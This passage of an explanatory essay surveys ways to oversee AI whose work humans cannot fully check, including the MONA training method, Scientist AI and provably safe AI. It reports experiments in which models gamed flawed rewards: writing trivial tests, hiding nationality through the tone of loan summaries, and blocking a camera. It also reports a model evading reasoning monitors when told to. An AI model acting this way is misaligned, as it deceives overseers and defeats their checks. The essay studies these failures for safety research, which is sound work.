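People can also evaluate the process that produced a piece of work. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because the suspect couldn't have invented so many consistent details. The same story from a superintelligent AI would be much weaker evidence, because the AI could have invented them. But if researchers learned to read an AI's intentions from its internal activity, they could have some confidence in work that they couldn't check directly.

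Carlsmith's research AI only has to match the best human experts, so people only have to recognise work at that level. Even this might be difficult. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pessimist about AI, who said that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, and still couldn't tell who was right even though both men were honest.

A related objection is that people want AI's help with alignment because they don't know how to do it themselves, so they will train AI to repeat their own mistakes. Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that people don't need to know the right answers in advance. They could train an AI to investigate questions as well as the best human researchers do, and to report its findings honestly. Its views might start out no better than its trainers' and then improve. The trainers would have to recognise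 good ways of investigating a question, which is easier than recognising the correct conclusion. This argument seems reasonable for experimental research, where people broadly agree about what a good investigation looks like. It is less convincing for subjects where they disagree about this.

### Whether people can judge philosophy

Philosophy is the clearest example of such a subject. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety since its early days, thinks that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) lists several ways humanity might do so, such as reflecting for a very long time before doing anything irreversible. Dai expects something to go wrong with each.

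Dai's essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* explains why philosophical work is hard to check. A proof can settle a dispute in mathematics, but perhaps no fixed number of arguments and replies can settle every dispute in philosophy. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that is allowed to keep changing its answer. It may eventually reach the correct answer and stop, but someone watching can't tell whether its current answer is final.

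Developers could train a model to rate arguments as human philosophers would, then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai grants that this might work. But philosophers also think of new arguments, and their standards change as they do so, in ways nobody can observe directly. A model of their present standards omits both processes. The search might also find arguments that are persuasive without being good, as Christiano's readers feared an approval-directed agent would.

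Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* with Dai, was more optimistic. He argued that if an AI accepts correction and its overseers care about philosophy, they could work on these questions together, including how to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Dai replied that this last question is itself philosophical, so AI may not help much with it unless people have already made progress. He conceded a significant chance that a fairly good future requires much less philosophy than he fears.

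Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* proposes that philosophers evaluate AIs for philosophical competence, which would help developers create AIs that are better at philosophy than people are now. Carlsmith provides some support for the idea that philosophers could do this evaluation, since he thinks analytic philosophers largely agree about what counts as good work even when they disagree about the answers. AIs developed using these shared standards could produce work that philosophers admire, but Dai asks whether its conclusions would also be true, and no experiment can currently answer that. Safety researchers may not need final answers, however, because they can often choose an action that is acceptable on several competing views, or delay one that can't be undone.

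### Two rejected papers

People can judge an open-ended research paper if they already know the problem extremely well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) used this to test AI agents. It took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write its own paper on each question. The human researchers then reviewed the agent's papers.

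One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all of the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors also found the initial hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

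The agents failed at interpreting the evidence and deciding what to do next. In the data project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. It never tried a fundamentally new approach, and instead wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers had told the agents about many of the same problems, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended accepting a draft. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

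Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. They repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software for running agents and saw mostly the same failures. The new model used a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied mainly on artificial ones, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions can show that a failure occurs, but not how common it is. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days for comparison. The agents also had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Several members of the core team acknowledge that they were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team also couldn't test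 Anthropic's strongest model at the time. But the scores were so low that these biases probably don't explain the rejections.

The study gives only limited evidence about the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because the bad work didn't fool anyone. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and people who ask AI for alignment research usually won't have. The data paper's mistake was to conclude from six failed detectors that no detector can work. The same kind of mistake could be easy to miss in a safety assessment if six tests for scheming found none and a developer in a hurry wanted to hear that the AI wasn't scheming.

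### Whether judgments can be broken into checkable parts

Carlsmith recommends many of the same experiments as Bowkis and colleagues. Bowkis and colleagues also want to test oversight methods on finished research that an AI hasn't seen, and on questions that only experts can answer. They are less confident than Carlsmith that success in these tests would carry over to a safety assessment.

Debate and similar methods break a large question into smaller ones so that people can check them. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about a large one. The answers are also hard to combine. If a claim follows logically from five others, people can check the five, but a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on each other, and existing methods don't have a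 good way to combine them.

In the example of the ten studies, a team that checked each study separately would find nothing wrong and still underestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred. But someone could ask which assumptions all ten studies share, which is a much smaller question than whether the AI is safe. People could reward an AI critic for finding an assumption they agree they had overlooked, and then look for evidence that doesn't depend on it. Breaking the judgment into smaller questions therefore seems useful against shared assumptions that somebody can name. It can't show that there are no others, so people should distrust any very small probability of scheming that comes mostly from one kind of evidence.

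Carlsmith's plan has a similar limit. An experiment on string theory can show that physicists used AI to reach the right answer, because somebody already knew that answer. Concluding that the same method works for the question "would this AI seize power if it could?" requires a further argument that the two cases are alike. Carlsmith accepts that any safety case is partly conceptual. He hopes that the new conceptual work needed for an AI at the level of human experts is small enough for people to do most of it themselves, which is easier to defend for the next generation of AI than for much later ones.

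### Whether mistakes would surface in time

Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent AI would take over when it really could, but he thinks experiments can still be useful. For example, before handing Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him. He adds that a new AI may not be able to take over immediately, in which case researchers could study it under confinement first.

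The comparison with Bob is a little too favourable. People trust Bob partly because many other people have held knives near their friends, and hardly any attacked anyone. No such record exists for AIs that could take over. But Carlsmith is right that evidence can support a prediction about a situation nobody has observed, and engineers rely on such predictions when they build something new.

How soon people discover a mistake in an alignment assessment probably depends on what the assessment missed. If it missed a tendency to flatter users or invent facts, the AI will do so every day, and people will notice and correct it. If it missed scheming, the AI has a reason to behave well until misbehaving would succeed, so people could not tell from months of good behaviour whether the assessment was right. Trial and error is therefore a reasonable safeguard against overlooked flattery or invented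 facts, but a poor one against overlooked scheming.

Small steps between generations would help with both. An AI that is only slightly more capable than its predecessor may reveal its faults by misbehaving clumsily enough that people can still stop it. Developers would have to wait long enough for this to happen, and treat it as evidence against their methods instead of a single fault to repair. If they can't wait and can't tell whether their pieces of evidence share a hidden assumption, they can still decline to deploy the AI, but they would give up whatever benefits it would have brought.

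## MONA: training an AI toward plans people understand

Declining to deploy an AI gives up everything it could have done. A less drastic option is to train it so that it has little reason to learn plans its overseers don't understand. This is the aim of MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), the method by Farquhar and colleagues that Filan and Lindner discussed in connection with Go. MONA's training includes a comprehension ceiling, a deliberate limit that keeps an AI to plans humans can understand. The method closely resembles Christiano's approval-directed agents, but in a form that people can train and test.

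MONA is meant to prevent bad behaviour that training rewards, but an AI that picked up a harmful goal in some other way could still act on it.

### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the most credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it as well as with its own. For an action at step *t*, the credit is

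*r<sub>t</sub>* + γ*r<sub>t+1</sub>* + γ²*r<sub>t+2</sub>* + … ,

where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. An action that earns nothing itself can still get a lot of credit if it leads to a large reward ten steps later. This is how an AI can learn a long plan that nobody taught it.

MONA drops every term after the first and puts a forecast by the overseer in their place:

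*r<sub>t</sub>* + *A<sub>t</sub>*.

*A<sub>t</sub>* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training is myopic (short-sighted) because it optimizes only for the current step, but the overseer looks ahead when giving approval, which makes the approval non-myopic. The AI can still learn to carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that make sense to the overseer.

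Suppose an AI runs a factory for two weeks. It earns no reward in the first week, and in the second week its reward is the reported increase in output.

| Action in the first week | Overseer's forecast | Reported gain in the second week | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a worn machine | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Recalibrate the output meter | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Reorder production for no reason anyone can see | 3 | 30 | 30 |

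Ordinary training teaches the AI to recalibrate the meter, which gains the factory nothing, while MONA teaches it to repair the machine. MONA works even if the overseer doesn't suspect tampering, as long as recalibrating the meter looks less useful than the repair. But if the meter were tamper-proof, ordinary training would teach the AI to use the new production order, worth 30, while MONA would still teach it to make the repair, worth 10.

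### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three artificial settings, each with a deliberately flawed reward. In each comparison, both kinds used the same rewards and differed only in whether earlier steps received credit for later rewards.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved simple programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for the program. A second copy of the model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The first copy then wrote the program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. The researchers told the model to be a "bad programmer" at the start, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

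After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model had learned to cheat. When asked to write a program that sorts a list of numbers, it wrote ten identical tests using an already sorted list, then a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward but did better on thorough tests the researchers had kept back. They repeated the experiment ten times with different random starting values.

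The second setting was a loan office. The same model read an invented application and summarised it without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any hint of it. The model then accepted or rejected the loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time, since all Welsh applicants deserved a loan and no English ones did. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

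MONA reached roughly that limit, and ordinary training exceeded it. Both models received at most a negligible penalty for mentioning nationality, but the model with ordinary training had learned to convey it through the tone of its summary. For a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary wrongly presented this as a favourable debt-to-income ratio when she was Welsh, but warned that she had "very little disposable income" when she was English and otherwise identical. Swapping nationalities greatly reduced this model's accuracy and made no difference to the MONA model.

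An accident in one run suggests that the monitor did not drive the model to use a code. The monitor's sign had been reversed, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid nationality in the tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before the training began.

The third setting allowed longer plans. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid had up to 50 moves to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 point for each box, less 0.01 per move, and the game ended when a camera saw a box go in. The agent could therefore cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from data the researchers released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect forecasts, it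 never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried versions between the two, in which they trained the agent to look a few steps ahead and used the overseer's forecast for what came after. The agent cheated more often as it was trained to look further ahead. When they added random errors to the forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range of distances at which it succeeded without cheating. That range was wider when blocking the camera took two or three boxes, since the agent then had to plan further ahead to cheat. In practice, nobody would know how many steps an undiscovered form of cheating takes.

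### Why a lower score can mean better work

Ordinary training maximises total reward, so MONA almost always earns less. The extra reward from ordinary training is worthless when it comes from repeated tests, hidden nationalities or a blocked camera. In all three settings, the researchers knew the true goal and had made the reward differ from it, so they could see that MONA served the goal better.

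The experiments used settings chosen to show that MONA can help, and it did. They don't show how often real rewards are flawed in ways that an AI can exploit over several steps, or how much MONA would lose where the reward is sound. In the factory example, MONA gains 10 when the reward has such a flaw and loses 20 when the reward is sound.

The programming result also depends on how the tests were graded. Filan (2025) asked Lindner why MONA didn't teach the model to write trivial tests, since these were correct and should have earned as much as thorough ones. Lindner thought the grader had probably given slightly better marks to thorough tests, although its instructions were only to check correctness. The researchers hadn't tried a grader that marked correctness alone. Lindner considers their version more realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. So MONA needs an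 overseer who at least slightly prefers the honest plan, even if they can't recognise cheating.

### Forecasts that ignore what happened

Under MONA, overseers must rate an action before they see how it turned out, though they would normally like to see the outcome first. If the overseer of the factory waited until the second week, saw a reported gain of 50, and rated the recalibration 50, MONA would teach the AI to tamper with the meter, just as ordinary training does. Christiano had warned that approval based on results would bring this danger back.

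Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this in the loan office experiment. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let that copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval instead of grading the summary itself. The model in training soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy towards the right answer, so nationality affected the decisions again.

Overseers can rate an action in many ways between a pure forecast and a rating based on results. The safest is to ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better to ask how useful the action would be if the AI carried on, and to judge this without watching what the AI does next. An overseer could also hand the forecast to a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on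 what will happen. In the loan office, though, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the forecast. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

Filan pointed out that partial foresight is therefore worse than either none or a lot. An overseer might approve a plan because they foresee its high reward but not the cheating that produces it. If they didn't foresee the reward, they would have no reason to approve the plan, and if they foresaw the cheating, they could reject it. Lindner agreed, but thought such cases would be fairly rare when one person imagines the consequences of an action. Filan's counterexample was an AI that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some target. The overseer can tell that the target is right and that the company or program will probably reach it, but not what it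 will do along the way.

Under this rule, people can still check finished work by its results. A drug company could run a trial of a medicine that a MONA-trained AI had designed, but it couldn't use the result to reinforce the steps that led to the medicine. An AI trained this way would therefore be less likely to propose treatments that work for reasons nobody can foresee, even though a trial could have shown that they work.

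### Ngo's objection

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training doesn't remove the incentive for long, manipulative plans. In his example, which Filan put to Lindner, an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer rates each paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. Suppose the AI plans a bestseller containing pro-AI propaganda. If the overseer foresees this book and likes it, perhaps because the imagined propaganda is persuasive, they give the first paragraph a high rating. Training then rewards a plan that spans the whole novel, even though the overseer has rated only one paragraph.

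Lindner accepted that an AI with such a plan could earn the highest possible approval, but he doubted that training would produce one. The AI in Ngo's story already plans far ahead and wants to manipulate people, while a typical AI at the start of training does neither. Training changes an AI a little at a time, and Lindner saw no reason why small changes towards manipulation would look better to the overseer than small changes towards good writing.

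Filan replied with a hypothetical counterexample. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that is slightly intoxicating. The overseer imagines taking it, feeling pleasantly woozy and giving it a good rating, so they give it a good rating now. The next version is slightly stronger. Lindner couldn't say why this wouldn't work, and instead asked how likely it was. Filan himself called the story unrealistic.

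Ngo also argued that an overseer can't avoid the problem by forecasting less precisely. To train an AI that builds rockets, the overseer has to know months in advance which bolts the rocket will need. Ngo thought that anyone who can foresee a plan in that much detail can also foresee the propaganda in enough detail to be swayed by it. An overseer who can't foresee that much will be safe from manipulation but unable to train a very capable AI.

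This objection is serious, but it probably overstates how much the overseer has to predict alone. Under MONA, the AI may explain an action before the overseer rates it. If the AI chooses an unusual bolt, it can show that the standard one would crack at the expected temperature, and an engineer can check that without having predicted the choice. An AI that plans propaganda would have to invent a false reason for its actions. Catching one misleading explanation is easier than catching a plan spread over a whole book, though Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that allowing explanations gives the AI more scope to mislead the overseer within a single step.

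### Cheating within one step

MONA doesn't prevent actions that look good immediately but aren't. For example, a chatbot can earn immediate approval by telling users what they want to hear. In the programming setting, the model could write a program that listed the expected answer to each test without solving the problem. This needed no preparation in the earlier step, so MONA couldn't prevent it. Lindner said this sometimes happened and that the researchers discouraged it with a small penalty for long programs.

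Farquhar and colleagues also show mathematically that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but does have an incentive to influence the approval that action receives. They therefore want developers to combine MONA with scalable oversight, such as AI critics. They argue that judging one step is easier than judging many. If an AI has ten options at each step, there are ten one-step plans but ten billion ten-step plans. A long plan can also lead into unfamiliar situations, where overseers may have little except the reward to judge by.

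Developers have to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately and too small for the AI to do anything disastrous within it. A step might be a single reply for a chatbot, but nobody knows how small a safe step would be for an AI far more capable than humans.

Smaller steps also require more ratings. If a project takes 10,000 steps and an expert spends one minute on each, rating the whole project once takes about four working weeks, and training usually requires many attempts. In practice, overseers would have to train another AI to imitate their ratings.

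### Where good approval would come from

In the camera experiments, the perfect forecasts came from an agent that had already solved the task correctly. Nobody would have such an agent for a task that needed a new AI. In March 2026, Heath, an independent researcher, tried to replace these forecasts with learned ones, in work that hasn't been peer reviewed. Heath reran part of the published code and confirmed the original comparison from the released data, but didn't repeat the full-length training.

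For the new experiments, Heath trained two simple programs, one to predict the probability that the agent would do the task as intended and the other to predict the probability that it would cheat. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the approval was based on perfect forecasts.

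The result provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at everything has few chances to cheat. Heath's agents also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. With more training, the agents might have learned the task or learned to cheat. The experiment is more useful as a warning about the 99.9% figure, which depends on forecasts that developers won't have.

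### What the ceiling gives up

A MONA agent won't learn harmful plans that nobody understands, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it also won't learn "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good", which may include moves like AlphaGo's move 37. Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad the harmful plans could be, how good the good strategies could be, and how likely training is to find each kind.

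The MONA paper argues that this training wouldn't limit an AI to its overseer's level of ability. It proves that if the forecast for each action is how well an expert would do after it, a MONA agent earns at least as much reward as an agent that copies the expert. At every step, the MONA agent takes the action after which the expert would do best, even if the expert wouldn't have thought of that action. This is another example of the generation-evaluation gap. The proof assumes perfect training and doesn't show how large the improvement over copying the expert would be.

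Lindner told Filan that he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent although he would never have thought of it. He thinks an AI trained on his ratings could therefore become a much better researcher than he is, and one trained on the ratings of better researchers could go further. In his view, MONA could produce an AI well above human level, good enough to deliver many of the benefits sought from advanced AI and perhaps to automate alignment research, with much less risk than ordinary training. He doesn't claim that it could match the best that ordinary training might achieve with a sound reward.

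This is untested, since none of the experiments required an AI to surpass the people overseeing it. Filan's proposed Go experiment would be a better test, but it was only an idea when the two men spoke. Some evidence also counts against Lindner's example. The NeurIPS reviewers were better at recognising poor papers than good ones, and a proposal that an experienced researcher thinks is excellent may still fail. Under MONA, the AI would learn only from the overseer's opinion beforehand, not from the failure.

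In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet, because AI systems could do only limited harm and people could still notice most cheating and correct it. They expected this to change. In their example, a company trains an AI to make money online, and the AI discovers that it can send ransomware. The company's scanner catches the malicious code, but if the company uses the scanner's warnings in ordinary training, the AI may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An AI trained with MONA wouldn't learn this, because compressing a file doesn't look more useful to an overseer.

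The assumption that AI can do only limited harm has become harder to defend. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* described its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step.

### The price of readable reasoning

MONA limits which plans an AI learns. Other researchers have tried to make an AI's individual answers more legible, meaning easier to check. Rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't train it to explain them clearly, and its explanations can get worse as its answers get better.

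Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to counter this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained three kinds of model in alternation. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong ones that the verifier also accepted. The verifier therefore had to get better at catching errors, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that even a small model could follow.

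As training went on, people with limited time also became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The same training therefore produces both a helpful model and one that is better at fooling human judges, and developers would have to be sure which of the two they were deploying.

The helpful prover became more accurate during the training, so a model can become more legible and more capable at once. But it might have improved more if it had been trained only to be correct. On hard problems the difference could be considerable, because a small verifier can't follow every correct argument.

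Developers also rely on readable reasoning to supervise AI at work. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring systems check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that this monitoring is less reliable for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

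OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and most of the worrying results come from tests in which people asked for evasion. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This lower rate is reassuring, but less so if the flags depend on reasoning that Astra has become better at controlling. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model's alignment that don't rely on reading its reasoning.

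Some of the pressure against readable reasoning is commercial. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a more efficient design called a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. Several safety experts told the magazine they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read how a model reached its answers. They weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

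An overseer using MONA could still rate a model's actions if its reasoning were unreadable, because the ratings apply to what the model does. But the overseer would lose one of the few ways to catch a misleading action within a single step, where MONA offers no protection.

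## Proposals to keep AI within human understanding

MONA trains an AI to stay within what humans can understand. Other proposals limit what an AI may do with its answers or what it may learn, or require a proof of safety before it acts.

### Advice instead of action

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised researchers who were trying to work out which goals to give a powerful AI. He asked why the AI should act on goals at all. Google Maps calculates a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky suggested a far more capable AI could work the same way. It would calculate which action best serves some purpose, then show the user that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. He called this kind of AI a "tool" and called an AI that carries out the action itself an "agent". He expected a tool to be much safer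 than an agent and still enormously useful.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools, partly because they are faster. If a tool makes a recommendation every second and its user needs a minute to consider each one, an agent can do the same work 60 times faster. Gwern also argued that acting makes an AI more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, which calculation to run next and which experiment would settle a question. A tool that can't make these choices learns less from the same resources, so it may even give worse advice.

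Developers have mostly chosen agents over tools, as Gwern predicted. The AI systems that rewrote Bun and searched viral DNA were agents, and a tool that needed approval at every step would have taken far longer. But people still judged the finished program and the DNA candidates. People can therefore use agents and still evaluate the results, though nobody approves most of the steps along the way.

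In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a more developed kind of tool called Scientist AI. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would summarise its reasons, and a person or another AI could ask it to justify any of them in more depth, as scientists do when they review each other's work.

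The proposal responds to Gwern's point about experiments. Suppose that in one experiment, one theory gives a 90% chance that a treated cell will die and a rival theory gives 10%. A system that only makes predictions can still identify this experiment as a better test of the two theories than one where they predict 50% and 55%. People could then run the better experiment.

Predictions can also influence events. If an AI forecasts that a candidate will lose, some of the candidate's supporters may not vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect.

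Proponents of Scientist AI expect three main benefits: faster science, especially in medicine; a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the chance of harm is too high; and help with building more intelligent AI safely. They would forgo agents that work without such a guardrail. They acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next to reach a goal, doing it and reporting the result. Preventing this would take security measures and laws as well as technical safeguards.

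Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical safety case. The training would teach the system to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it could learn from human writing without adopting the writers' goals. It would never reward an answer for its effects on the world, because such rewards would teach the system to manipulate people. LawZero says that under stated conditions the chance of training a dangerous system this way is extremely small, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers.

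If its conditions hold, such an argument can show that the training doesn't encourage manipulation, but only experiments can show how useful the system would be. The system was still under construction in November 2026. Bengio isn't relying on it alone, and in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he also urges companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI.

### Limits on what the AI learns

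*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses two proposals that restrict the AI more severely. In the first, microscope AI, researchers train a model to predict data and then examine its internal workings to find out what it has learned. The model never takes or recommends actions, and people use the knowledge to make their own decisions. The attempt to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero was a small example of this approach, although AlphaZero was trained to win games rather than to predict data.

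Microscope AI meets the strictest standard of any of these proposals, since people must understand a discovery before they can use it. Hubinger thinks it could still work well for running a company or directing AI research, where a few good decisions matter a lot and a human decision-maker adds little to the cost. It would not work for controlling a robot's fingers, or for making millions of small decisions that nobody could afford to hire people for.

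It also depends on tools that can detect whether a model is only predicting or also searching for ways to achieve something. Hubinger doubts that prediction and search can always be separated. A model that can correctly answer "what is the best action for this person?" must somehow be comparing actions.

The second proposal, STEM AI, is to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The model would learn very little about people, which would make it hard for it to deceive them. People could test its results without following its reasoning, as they test a predicted protein structure in a laboratory. Hubinger thinks this kind of AI could bring greater economic gains than any other kind of advanced AI, and could produce cures for major diseases.

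STEM AI could not be used for tasks that require knowledge of people, including most alignment research. Hubinger warns that this could leave the world worse off, since the new technology might make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer. The restriction may also make AI less useful within science. Park points out that the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was a general-purpose system, not one designed for mathematics. This suggests that developers would be abandoning a very successful approach, although a specialised model might also have succeeded.

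### Proof before action

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) would allow an AI that humans cannot understand at all, provided that a computer can prove its actions safe. The proof needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks that, if the world model is right, the AI's actions meet the specification.

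One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to refuse any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a poison. The world model describes how molecular structures cause disease. Before the machine makes a sequence, the verifier must establish that the risk is below a cautious limit.

People check the world model and the specification. They don't have to understand the AI or even read the proof, because a program checks the proof. That program can be a few hundred lines long, much like the small kernel that checks proofs in Lean. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this approach to work for self-driving cars, power grids and secure software, and perhaps eventually for managing the climate. They also think it would make public oversight easier, because regulators could dispute a written specification and rival countries could check each other's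 proofs without needing trust.

They prefer proof to testing partly because of the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers later used better theory to reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

But a proof is only as good as its world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds in the real world for *n* steps with probability at least

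(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With ε at 0.1%, this is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The specification is also difficult to write, because nobody has a precise definition of harm that works everywhere, and an imprecise one makes reward hacking more likely.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This is a good reason to think such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could audit them, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or readability. They suggest allowing for a range of things people might do and proving that the AI's action is safe for all of them. This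 would avoid the need for exact predictions, but it would also rule out safe actions that can't be proved safe.

### A legal limit

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a limit that doesn't require anyone to judge an AI's work. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to prevent the development of systems with all three, at least until people know how to control them, and to encourage powerful tools with only one or two. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable but narrow, and doesn't act on its own.

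Aguirre would cap the computation used to train a model at 10<sup>27</sup> operations and the computation used to run it at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. He would hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that come close to combining all three properties. He expects tools to deliver most of what people want from AI, including medical and scientific progress, while society gives up general-purpose autonomous workers and superintelligence.

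Inspectors can measure computing power much more easily than comprehensibility. But computing power is an indirect measure, and governments would have to lower the caps on it as developers learned to build more capable systems with less computing. A system under the caps could also produce work that nobody can evaluate. AlphaFold's predictions would be an example if laboratories couldn't measure the structures of proteins.

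### Finding errors and contesting decisions

Supporters of a ceiling think it has benefits besides safety. If people can follow the reasons for a decision, they can look for the mistake when it goes wrong, and anyone it harms can argue against it.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) explains why a document that justifies a decision is becoming unreliable evidence that somebody understands the decision. Engineers used to learn a system thoroughly in order to write a good safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe. AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody involved understands.

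Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves an AI system should have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The approver should also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues tried the method by playing the roles in an invented robotics company, and found that it led them to improve the safety case. They haven't yet tested whether real decision-makers could meet this standard.

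Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses a court case to show why being able to contest decisions matters. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, even though its developer kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and said the program couldn't determine a sentence. Rost calls the problem of secrecy opacity, which disclosure or better tools for examining the program could cure. Incomprehensibility is worse, because if an AI's reasoning is beyond any human mind, a defendant could see all of it and still have no way to dispute it.

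### Legitimacy and competence

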